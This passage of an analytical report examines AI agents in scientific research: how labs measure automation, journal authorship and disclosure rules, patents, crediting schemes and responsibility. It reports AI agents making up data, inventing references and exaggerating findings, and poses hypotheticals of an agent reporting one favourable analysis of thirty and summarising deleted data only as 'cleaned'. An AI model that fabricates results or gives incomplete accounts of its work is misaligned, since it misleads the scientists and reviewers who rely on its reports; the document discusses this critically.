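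Carrying text between programs is clerical work that better software would remove. A person's signal to continue or stop matters more, even without reasons, because it lets them end weak projects before they become papers. Both cases involved human decisions before review, but they show that people needed to make rather few, and that reviewers could not be relied on to reject what came out. Peer review is also a limited test, since reviewers normally see a manuscript and not the failed attempts behind it. Researchers have since caught The AI Scientist-v2 making up data.

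### How laboratories measure the division of work

Workshop papers are a small sample. AI companies use agents for research every day, and in September 2026 two of them published figures on how they divide the work between people and agents.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

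Claude led less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 per cent was at the collaborative level (AL3).

"Leads" is a slightly misleading word for AL4, which describes who carries out a task after somebody has set it. A person may still have chosen the task and kept the right to reject the result. The steep rise also depends on where the AL4 threshold is set. If many tasks were just short of it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it by August.

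The ratings may also be unreliable because Anthropic used its own models to judge the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A model could overrate the contribution of a similar model, and the records may leave out a lunch conversation in which two scientists decided what to try. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

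Still, work records are probably better evidence than what Anthropic had before. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

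OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

That definition depends heavily on the phrase "under human direction." OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so the agents often needed help even when they succeeded. An AI classifier produced the figures on success and intervention, and a count of interventions does not distinguish a correction that saved the project from a small clarification.

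OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of the text its coding agents produced. This suggests that researchers delegate execution more readily than direction. But the amount of text is a poor guide to influence, because a decision to abandon an experiment fits in one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines.

The two companies' numbers cannot be compared directly. A task that Claude "leads" could include several interventions, and OpenAI's intern might lead some tasks and collaborate on others. Both companies describe agents doing much of the work on tasks that people have chosen, which is short of a fully autonomous laboratory.

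METR has since examined Anthropic using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

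### Explaining the middle

Someone who sees only the start and end of a project cannot explain what happened in between. Suppose the analysis agent in the drug screen tries thirty ways of processing the measurements and reports the one that makes a compound look effective. The scientist can run the final code and get the same figure without knowing about the other 29. If each analysis had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one among thirty would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent.

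*Claw AI Lab* (2026), which describes another research system, objects to hidden pipelines for related reasons. The common failures it lists include experiments that run only partly and tables that do not match the real output. The system's users can watch the agents, inspect intermediate files, step in at any stage and return the project to an earlier state. The system beat AutoResearchClaw by about 16 points out of 100 on three research topics and by 5 on a reproduction task. But it ran in fully autonomous mode for this test, and two language models graded the papers, so the scores are not evidence that human intervention helped.

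Supporters of autonomous runs reply that nobody should publish the output unchecked. Sun and colleagues describe the human as the "final adversary", who can block anything from advancing, and say that AGON does not decide which results matter. Sakana AI predicted that scientists would "move up the food chain" and keep an important role. On this view, the scientist need not watch the thirty analyses. She can have someone test the compound again on fresh samples, and if the effect was a fluke, it will probably disappear.

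This is a good answer when a fresh test is available and affordable. It is less convincing for a long report full of interpretation. If about one statement in five is wrong and the reader doesn't know which, she has to check them all, which uses up some of the time the agents saved.

Checking at the end also depends on the checker getting the agents' records. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs of the research process along with the code. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent came with code, but only 38 per cent came with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. If an agent ran 30 analyses and reported only one, a reviewer would need the traces to find the other 29, because the final code might contain only the reported one.

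## The case for leaving authorship and accountability to people alone

Publishers and research-ethics bodies mostly agree that only people can be authors, and that authors answer for everything in the paper, including the parts an agent produced. If somebody discovers that an agent ran thirty analyses and reported only one, the journal will write to the people named on the paper.

The argument behind it has four steps:

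1. An author must approve the finished work and agree to answer for it.
2. Software can do neither.
3. Software therefore cannot be an author.
4. The people named as authors answer for the whole work.

### Testing the steps

The argument starts from the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, helped to draft or critically review the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it.

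In practice, journals make exceptions to this. They list scientists who died before publication and can neither approve the paper nor answer letters about it. In 2015, two teams at the CERN particle physics laboratory published a joint estimate of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, hardly any of whom could have defended every part. In both cases other authors can answer for the work, but the humans on a paper by three chemists and an agent could do the same. A better defence of the first step is that listing an author amounts to a promise that they will answer for the work, and readers shouldn't have to work out which authors can keep it.

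The second step depends on what "answer for" means. An agent has nothing to lose if the result is wrong, even though it can type that it approves a draft, and a good one could explain its code, rerun an analysis and write a correction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities.

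These are facts about current law and products, and a legislature could change some of them. The company that makes an agent is already a legal entity and could in principle sign for a paper. But it has probably never seen the paper, and journals do not ask microscope makers to answer for what scientists conclude using their instruments.

The third step follows from the first two, but it concerns only authorship. ICMJE reserves authorship for "those who deserve credit and can take responsibility for the work", so an author must meet both conditions. People who meet only some of the criteria go in the acknowledgments, with a note of what they did, so credit without full accountability already exists. The argument therefore leaves room to credit an agent outside the author list.

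The argument for barring agents from authorship also does not depend on their contributing little. King claims that AI systems can already originate hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results. If he is right, software can meet ICMJE's first criterion for authorship. The argument would hold even as agents improved, because they would still have nothing to lose if the work was wrong.

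The criteria could leave a paper with no author when agents do most of the work. ICMJE does not consider general supervision of a research group enough for authorship. If someone gives a team of agents a broad topic and approves the paper they write, a strict editor could decide that she only supervised and does not qualify as an author.

The fourth step needs a further premise, because software's inability to answer for its work does not by itself mean that someone else must. Journals have chosen to give that duty to the named authors, who partly share it among themselves. ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part, so a biologist can pass a question about the statistics to the statistician. If an agent did the statistics, the biologist has to deal with the question. Authors agree only to make sure that questions about accuracy are investigated and resolved,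 not to guarantee that every figure is right.

### How journals made the rule

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks scientists were naming it as an author. In January 2023, *Nature*'s news team found at least four papers and preprints that did so. One preprint, which tested ChatGPT on questions from the United States medical licensing exam, listed it among twelve authors, but the version later published in a journal did not. Another of these was an editorial in a nursing journal, whose editor said that ChatGPT had been credited by mistake.

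*Nature* announced on 24 January that it would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers must document their use of one. Two days later Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, went further and banned AI-generated text. COPE published its position on 13 February. The editors could act this quickly because they already had a definition of authorship that excluded software.

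Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that in November the *Science* journals dropped their ban on AI-generated text, which they called a "very restrictive stance", and allowed authors to use AI if they declared it. This fits the argument from accountability, since a scientist can check and defend a paragraph that she did not write.

### What authors must disclose

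Every revision since has kept the bar on AI authors. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January, but it still excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The consequences for people are now clearer, as ICMJE warns in *Use of AI by Authors* that hiding AI use may require corrective action and may in some circumstances count as misconduct. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it also asks people to name the tool and its purpose.

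COPE's position still has its 2023 wording. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's newer retraction guidelines recommend retracting papers that misrepresent how they were made, including through "undisclosed involvement" of AI.

In March 2026, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, still exempted AI copy editing from disclosure in *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*. In the replacement, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, the publisher tells authors to declare it. *Science* still has exemptions, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Resisting A.I. Slop* from an editorial by Thorp.

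| Body | Where authors disclose AI use | Exempt | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter; also acknowledgments for writing help, methods for data collection, analysis or figures | Nothing named | AI as an author; AI output as a primary source |
| COPE | Methods or a similar section | Nothing named | AI as an author |
| *Nature* | Methods for research use, and an AI Use Declaration at the end | Nothing named | AI as an author; most AI-generated images |
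| *Science* | Cover letter and acknowledgments | Editing for clarity; help with gathering references | AI as an author; AI-generated figures |

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary from August, also sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing language is low-risk, or "green". "Amber" uses, such as suggesting a method or finding patterns in exploratory data, need human verification and disclosure. "Red" uses are forbidden and include inventing data and presenting an AI system's hypotheses or conclusions as a person's own.

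Testing a hypothesis from Google's Co-Scientist is probably amber if the scientist discloses its source. A complete paper by The AI Scientist-v2 is probably red even with full disclosure, because the publisher does not allow AI to determine conclusions. Data cleaning is green. That seems too lenient, because the publisher expects green uses to be reversible and verifiable, and a cleaning mistake can spread to every later analysis.

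Some of the disclosure rules also suit chatbots better than agents. Springer Nature asks for tool versions, dates of use and prompts, and the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of which elements AI generated. An author who asked a chatbot three questions can report all this in a paragraph, but a long autonomous run may involve thousands of prompts, most of which the agents wrote for each other.

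Few authors seem to disclose help from language models. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose such help. They also cite evidence that disclosure lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Because the 1.5 per cent is a share of all manuscripts, it does not measure how many authors broke a rule. Still, disclosure makes a manuscript's reception slightly worse, and authors who stay quiet usually risk little. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable.

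### Conferences and arXiv

Machine-learning conferences can punish authors quickly by rejecting a paper without review. ICML, one of the largest, banned text written by language models in 2023. It now allows such text but doesn't let AI be listed as an author, and ICML 2026 rejected papers by people who had broken its AI rules as reviewers. ICLR 2026 requires authors to disclose any use of a language model, holds them responsible for what it produces, and can immediately reject papers that break these rules. NeurIPS required less disclosure in 2025, asking authors to describe AI use only if it was an important, original or unusual part of their method, and exempting editing.

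ArXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, has no reviewers to catch mistakes. Since January 2023, it has held authors fully responsible for their papers, however the text was produced. It also asks them to report significant use of AI tools and tells them not to list those tools as authors. In October 2025, after a flood of AI-written survey papers, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review.

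In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for individual authors if their paper contains incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked the AI output. Such evidence would include invented references or a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors must get their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

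This test is sensible because moderators do not have to prove that AI wrote the paper or that its findings are wrong. A leftover chatbot remark is enough to show that somebody signed without reading. But the test only catches careless people, since an author can pass it by deleting the remark, even if the analysis is bad.

### Inventions and copyright

United States patent law also bars software from being named as an inventor, but for a different reason. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. They left open whether a person can patent something they invented with the help of AI.

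In February 2024, the United States Patent and Trademark Office tried to define how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI. Borrowing a test that courts use for joint inventors, it required at least one person to have made a significant contribution. Giving an AI system a problem was not enough, and recognising that its answer was useful might not be either. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough, as could conducting a successful experiment using the output.

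In November 2025, the office withdrew this guidance. It reasoned that the joint-inventor test is for dividing an invention among people, so it doesn't apply to a person and a machine. The replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and uses the ordinary test of conception, which requires an inventor to have formed in her mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Courts consider the idea complete when somebody with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiment.

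Conception is about who had the idea, so contribution matters here in a way it does not in the argument about authorship. A person cannot become the inventor just by agreeing to answer for the invention.

Suppose the scientist in the drug screen asks a design agent for a new molecule that blocks the parasite's protein. The agent proposes twelve structures and explains how to make each one. She picks the seventh, a laboratory makes it, and it kills the parasite. Did she conceive the invention?

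There is a good case that she did not invent the compound. To conceive a new compound, a person normally has to know its structure and a way to make it, and she had only a goal until the agent gave her both. If a human chemist had given her the same list, the chemist would have been the inventor, and picking the seventh structure would not have made her one.

The scientist's lawyer could reply that nobody else conceived the invention. If the agent is laboratory equipment, the scientist reading its output was the first person to have the complete idea in mind. Chemists can also patent a compound they made by accident, once they recognise what they have.

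Under the 2024 guidance, her claim to be the inventor would have been weak, although the laboratory test might have helped. The 2025 guidance does not clearly settle the question. The first argument seems better, because she received the idea complete. However, the patent office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so she might well get her patent. A rival could challenge her inventorship in court years later. If the rival won, the court would probably invalidate the patent, since no other person could be named as the inventor.

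She would be in a much stronger position if she changed the seventh molecule slightly. Suppose she sees that the liver would break it down, replaces one group of atoms with another, and works out how to make the new version. She would then have thought of the structure she wants to patent before anybody made it, and dated notes would help her prove this.

Copyright law has a similar gap. Thaler tried to register an image with another of his AI systems as the author, but in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author. The judges noted that much of the Copyright Act assumes one, for instance by tying the length of protection to the author's lifetime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

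Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he had raised it too late. The case therefore does not settle how much a person has to add to count as the author. In January 2025, the Copyright Office said that prompts alone are generally not enough, although people can own the copyright in what they write, arrange or modify themselves. If an agent drafts a whole paper from one instruction, the people who sign it may be accountable for the whole text while owning the copyright in very little of it.

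### Responsibility for work the signer did not direct

Critics of the human-only rule object that it assigns full responsibility to people who may have directed little of the work. The scientist in the drug screen may have set a goal on Monday and received a finished report on Friday. If the report is wrong, she faces a retraction, even though she never knew about the choice that caused the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

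Supporters reply that the rule gives her the same reason to check the work as authors have always had. She can ask for the logs, repeat the experiment, add a checkpoint next time or refuse to put her name on the report. If responsibility were split between her, the agent's developer and the laboratory, each might leave the checking to the others.

How well this works depends on what checking can achieve. Let q be the probability that the report contains a serious error, r the chance that her check would find it, and s the chance that somebody else would expose it after publication. If exposure would cost her L and the check costs c, then self-interest favours checking when

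q × r × s × L > c.

Suppose q is 0.1, r is 0.5, s is 0.2, and exposure would be as bad for her as losing 1,000 hours of work. The left-hand side is 10 hours, so a check is worth her while if it takes less time than that. Now suppose the agents' logs are closed to her, and r falls to 0.05. The check is then worth only one hour. Doubling the penalty would raise this to two hours, while opening the logs would bring it back to ten. (These numbers are illustrative, and many scientists would check anyway because they want to be right.)

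The rule therefore works best alongside good records and short, effective checks, but it provides neither. Checking AI output takes work. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) quotes Thorp, who found that using AI tools to look for errors and omissions in papers at *Science*, and evaluating their output, took "more human effort, not less".

The reply also assumes that a signer is free to refuse. A doctoral student may have had no say in her supervisor's decision to use agents, and may need the paper to graduate. She can meet all four of ICMJE's criteria without having had the authority to stop a run. A student who signs willingly may still be unable to tell when the statistics are wrong if she has always left them to an agent. Physicists and other researchers at a 2025 workshop in Aachen reaffirmed that people remain accountable for scientific results, but they also discussed the risk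 that reliance on AI will erode researchers' skills (Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues, 2025, in *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research*).

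## The case for naming and crediting the machine's part

A journal can bar AI agents from authorship and still leave readers unsure what an agent did. If an agent had the idea for a study but the paper lists two biologists and doesn't mention agents, readers will assume the idea was the biologists'. The biologists have little reason to correct them, because crediting the agent would make their own part look smaller. Supporters of open credit therefore want papers to name the machine and describe what it contributed.

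*Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025), the announcement of a conference that required AI authors, says existing norms encourage researchers to hide or minimise AI's contributions. James Zou, the Stanford computer scientist who co-organised the conference, attributed this partly to stigma, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*.

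Recording what an agent did is a much smaller step than listing it as an author. A journal could require a detailed record and keep its ban on AI authors, and most large publishers already ask for some disclosure. The worry about hidden contributions is a good reason for better records but a weaker one for AI authorship, because a scientist who is embarrassed about using an agent will probably leave it off the author list too.

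### Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference took place online on 22 October 2025, and more than 1,800 people registered. It required an AI agent to be the main contributor to each paper, "akin to a sole first author". The agent was supposed to write the code and text and make the figures. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but had to document their contributions.

The rule gives first authorship for carrying out the work. A scientist could come up with the hypothesis, and the agent would still be first author because it ran the code and drafted the text.

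*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models then scored the other 253 from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose 48 papers, all of which had an AI model as first author.

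Authors also had to declare how much of the work AI did at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They gave each stage a letter:

- A: people did at least 95 per cent
- B: people did 50 to 95 per cent
- C: AI did 50 to 95 per cent
- D: AI did at least 95 per cent

| What authors declared | Submitted papers | Accepted papers |
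|---|---|---|
| D at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

People were more involved in developing hypotheses and designing experiments than in analysis and writing. If the percentages cover all the papers, the organisers accepted about 7 of the 59 fully automated papers, those with a D at every stage (12 per cent), and 41 of the other 194 (21 per cent). Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. But papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were accepted almost as often as the rest, and so few fully automated papers were accepted that a few different decisions would have changed the comparison.

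It is also unclear what 95 per cent of a hypothesis would be, so the declarations have the same problem as Lenat's 60/40 split. Agents4Science did not accept work done mainly by people, which gave authors a reason to exaggerate AI's share, whereas in an ordinary journal they have a reason to understate it. The conference therefore could not show whether authors would be more honest if ordinary journals allowed AI authors.

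Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, the conference's list of papers, combines the four letters into an autonomy score out of 12. If an A counts as 0 and a D as 3, a paper scores 3 whether AI supplied only the hypothesis or did only the writing, a difference most readers would care a lot about.

The written comments were more informative than the letters. Authors complained of invented references, exaggerated findings and faulty code, and one wrote that the AI struggled to come up with experiments beyond the templates it had been given. Only 111 of the 253 papers had no suspicious references in an automatic check. The check flagged any reference that a web search could not match, so some of the flagged ones may have been real.

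One of the three award-winning papers studied how lower towing fees in San Francisco affected people on low incomes. Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on it, said the AI sped up the computing but kept using the wrong date for the fee change. She thought humans still drove the core scientific work. Anyone who judged the paper by its first author would underestimate her part, just as readers could overestimate the two biologists' part.

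### What critics said

Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025) quotes Raffaele Ciriello, who studies digital innovation at the University of Sydney, calling the idea "an amusing curiosity" at best. He said before the conference that nobody should mistake its output for scholarship. He sees science as a collective human activity that depends on interpretation, judgment and critique.

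Others criticised the reviewing. Matthew Gombolay, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed to research suggesting that AI reviewers are worse than people at judging novelty and significance. He would have preferred an existing conference to assign papers randomly to human or AI review and see which produced more breakthroughs. James Evans, a computational social scientist at the University of Chicago, thought many language models were too nice to produce the disagreement that groundbreaking work needs.

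The review scores support Evans's complaint about one of the three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 and differed from the human experts by an average of 2.73 points. It called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that the paper reported only its positive results. GPT-5 gave much lower scores, averaging 2.30, and differed from the experts by 0.91 points.

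These are good reasons to doubt the papers and the reviews, but not to hide AI's part. Someone who agrees with Ciriello would presumably want to know which papers an agent wrote. The organisers published the submissions, reviews and checklists, so sceptics could examine them. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist.

### CRediT, GAIDeT and AICID

The CRediT list has 14 contributor roles, including conceptualisation, software, formal analysis, supervision and two kinds of writing. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used the CRediT statements from 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers to see whether teams divided their work differently after ChatGPT appeared. After allowing for differences such as field and team size, the share of a team credited with writing was 2.7 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022. For teams of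 ten, that is about one fewer person credited with writing in every four papers.

Language models may have done some of the work that the missing people would have done. Readers cannot confirm this from the statements, because journals use CRediT to describe what people did. If an agent takes over a colleague's analysis, the statement no longer lists the colleague in that role and lists nothing in their place.

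Researchers use the Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) to declare which tasks they delegated to AI, such as forming hypotheses or drafting text, while people keep responsibility for the result. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) want to build on such schemes. They think records should also distinguish between kinds of human work, such as overseeing a model or setting its constraints, which current authorship rules fail to recognise.

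Delegation describes the work well when a scientist asks for an analysis and gets it, but less well when an agent proposes something nobody asked for.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a permanent identifier for each AI scientist, modelled on the ORCID numbers that many human researchers have. Vidal and Monperrus had both worked on Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, attracted citations and was invited to review a paper. An AICID record would list the agent's name and type, its underlying model and version, and its published work. It would also link to the ORCID of the agent's operator, who would have to log in to register the agent. If a paper turned out to contain invented data, the journal could trace the operator. A prototype exists. The paper takes no side on whether AI should be an author.

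They suggest that publishers could use the identifier to enforce their existing policies by rejecting or redirecting papers that declare one. But this would give authors a reason not to declare it. It is also not entirely clear what the number identifies. The operator decides whether an agent keeps its number when its model changes, so one identifier could cover two rather different systems. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can also be copied, create sub-agents and modify the software around them.

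### Four records of the same paper

Suppose the drug screen leads to a paper. The scientist chose a parasite protein and asked her agents for a compound that blocks it. One compound killed the parasite but barely affected the protein. Without being asked, the analysis agent suggested that the compound starves the parasite of iron. A colleague designed and ran a laboratory test, which supported the suggestion. The agent drafted the paper, and the scientist revised it.

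| Scheme | What it might record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| CRediT | Scientist: conceptualisation, supervision, reviewing and editing. Colleague: methodology, investigation | Any sign of the agent |
| Agents4Science letters | Hypothesis C, experiments A, analysis D, writing C | What the agent's idea was |
| GAIDeT | The authors delegated forming hypotheses, analysing data and drafting text to a named tool | That nobody asked for the iron hypothesis |
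| AICID | The agent's number, model and version, with the scientist as operator | What the agent did for this paper |

The CRediT entry would mislead readers even though it is true. Conceptualisation covers setting the aims of the research, which the scientist did, but most readers would also assume that she thought of the iron hypothesis. The letter for the hypothesis is debatable too. Another author might choose B because a person picked the disease and the protein.

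One sentence would fill most of the gaps: "The analysis agent proposed the iron hypothesis, unprompted, after seeing the results for compound 7." For readers who want more detail, the scientist could publish a log of how she supervised the agents, as *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) recommends for scientific software written with AI.

King warns that one defective model could spread the same hidden mistake through thousands of papers. If databases stored AICID records, someone could use the model and version to search for the affected papers. A sentence in the acknowledgments would be much harder to find.

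### Whether a machine can deserve credit

The agent in this example had the idea that made the paper worth publishing. King argues that credit should depend on who made the intellectual contribution that caused the discovery, regardless of who wrote the paper. A system would deserve substantial credit if evidence showed that it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. He worries that refusing to name such a system could obscure how a discovery was actually made.

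King would list the agent as a contributor rather than an author, with a permanent, citable identity and a statement of how much it did and how far it acted on its own initiative. People would remain the paper's guarantors. His proposal differs from the Agents4Science rule, under which the iron hypothesis would count for less than the coding and writing.

Judging contributions by their importance can also favour people. *Physics Is All You Need?* describes a software project in which an agent did most of the coding and debugging. A physicist spent much less time on it but redesigned the architecture, rejected a bad fix and identified the correct formula. None of the agents in the study could have replaced the physicist at those points, and the paper argues that being irreplaceable should count for more than the volume of work. The paper would reserve authorship for people until agents can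 question, without prompting, whether they are solving the problem in the right way, and can defend their answers.

The main objection to crediting a machine is that credit exists to reward and motivate people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes credit as the currency of hiring, promotion and grants. It cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that recognition from peers is the only reward science as an institution can give. The analysis agent has no career to advance, and it would work the same way tomorrow whether or not it received credit.

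*The sounds of science* (2019) made a similar objection before ChatGPT existed, arguing that listing AI as a co-author was not meaningful, partly because AI could not benefit from the credit. The company behind the agent could benefit, though. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying a model's developer a share of the income from a discovery, with the main reward going to the human expert who set the agent's constraints. This would reward people and companies without requiring the agent to be an author.

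The objection is a convincing case against rewarding the agent. But credit also shows readers where a claim came from, and *The sounds of science* itself warned that leaving AI out could mislead them about how scientists had obtained and verified a result. Suppose three laboratories propose the iron hypothesis in the same year. Readers may assume that they reached it independently. If all three got it from the same model, their agreement is closer to one suggestion repeated three times, although separate laboratory tests would still count as separate evidence.

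The origin of a claim also matters for rewarding the right people. Two chemists might apply for the same job, each with a paper containing an important new hypothesis. One came up with her hypothesis herself, while the other approved one that an agent suggested. If neither paper mentions an agent, the hiring committee will credit both with the same talent. Castellacci and colleagues argue that science's reward system depends on tracing contributions, and that AI disrupts this in a way that human writing did not.

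These replies justify recording the machine's part but not making it an author. A contributor statement can explain that the agent proposed the iron hypothesis, whereas its name in the author list would show only that it did something. Either way, the journal has to trust the authors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written, can only mark wording, while scientists earn credit for results. If the scientist writes up the agent's iron hypothesis in her own words, the journal would need the agent's logs to find out where it came from, and she is probably the one who has them.

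## The case for tying responsibility to judgment and control

Suppose the journal does get the agent's logs, and they show that the agent thought of the iron hypothesis. If the hypothesis turns out to be wrong, the editors still have to work out who should have noticed. Some writers think this question matters more than whether anyone used AI. They want responsibility to rest with whoever could have understood the judgment and changed it.

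*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) criticizes institutions for mostly asking whether people used AI, whether they disclosed it and how to detect hidden use. The answers can be the same for very different conduct. A peer reviewer who writes her own assessment and has a model tidy the English would tick the same box on a disclosure form as one who pastes in a model's objections and could not explain them if the authors wrote back.

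An invented case helps to compare the arguments. A doctoral student is studying whether a soil bacterium helps wheat survive drought. He has 200 treated pots and 200 untreated ones, and half the plants in each group have died. He gives the data to an agent that his university rents from a company, and goes home. Some of the treated pots have a new type of sensor, which reads zero once a plant is dead. The agent mistakes the zeros from 40 dead plants for sensor faults and deletes those pots from the data. The measured survival rate of the treated plants rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, so the bacterium seems to work.

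The agent's log lists the deleted pots, but in its summary the agent writes only that it "cleaned the data". The student reads the summary and copies the phrase into his paper. His supervisor chose the sensors and would have recognised the zeros at once, but she sees only the draft. She asks for a clearer graph and signs as co-author.

### Four barriers from 1996

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making people less likely to step forward and answer for harm. On her account, people are to blame for a harm if they helped to cause it by acting wrongly or carelessly. She described four barriers that hide who these people are or let them avoid blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning.

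| Barrier | What happens | What somebody might say about the wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody can tell whose fault it was | "He ran it, she signed it and the company built it" |
| Bugs | People treat errors as an unavoidable part of software | "Every agent gets some outliers wrong" |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop looking for a person | "The agent deleted the pots" |
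| Ownership without liability | Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it | "The terms of service tell users to check everything" |

The agent deleted the pots, but Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues point out that the excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because even a well-built statistical system makes some errors. Still, if everyone knows that agents get some outliers wrong, the supervisor has good reason to ask about them.

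The problem of many hands is the hardest of the four here. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can solve its technical side, which is tracing a harm to its source. In the wheat study that would take minutes, because the log lists the 40 pots. But the student who could open the log wasn't able to recognise the mistake, and the supervisor, who could have, never saw the log.

### When nobody had enough control

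In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that no one is responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is therefore responsible for it as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

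This rule fails for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, since nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed. He thinks society is unlikely to give up these machines. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through insurance and taxes.

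On this reasoning, the company could say it knew nothing about the sensors, the student could say he was asleep, and the supervisor could say she didn't know about the run. But the lift caused harm as soon as it left the executive waiting, while the agent's mistake did little harm until the student and supervisor submitted a paper. They had weeks to look at the log, so their lack of control during the night does not excuse them. The responsibility gap is therefore much narrower in research than for lifts.

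The responsibility gap also widens when checking is impractical. Matthias discusses a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert confirm each diagnosis, arguing that if every machine could have a human expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, nobody would need an agent whose log takes as long to check as doing the analysis by hand.

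### When blame falls on the nearest person

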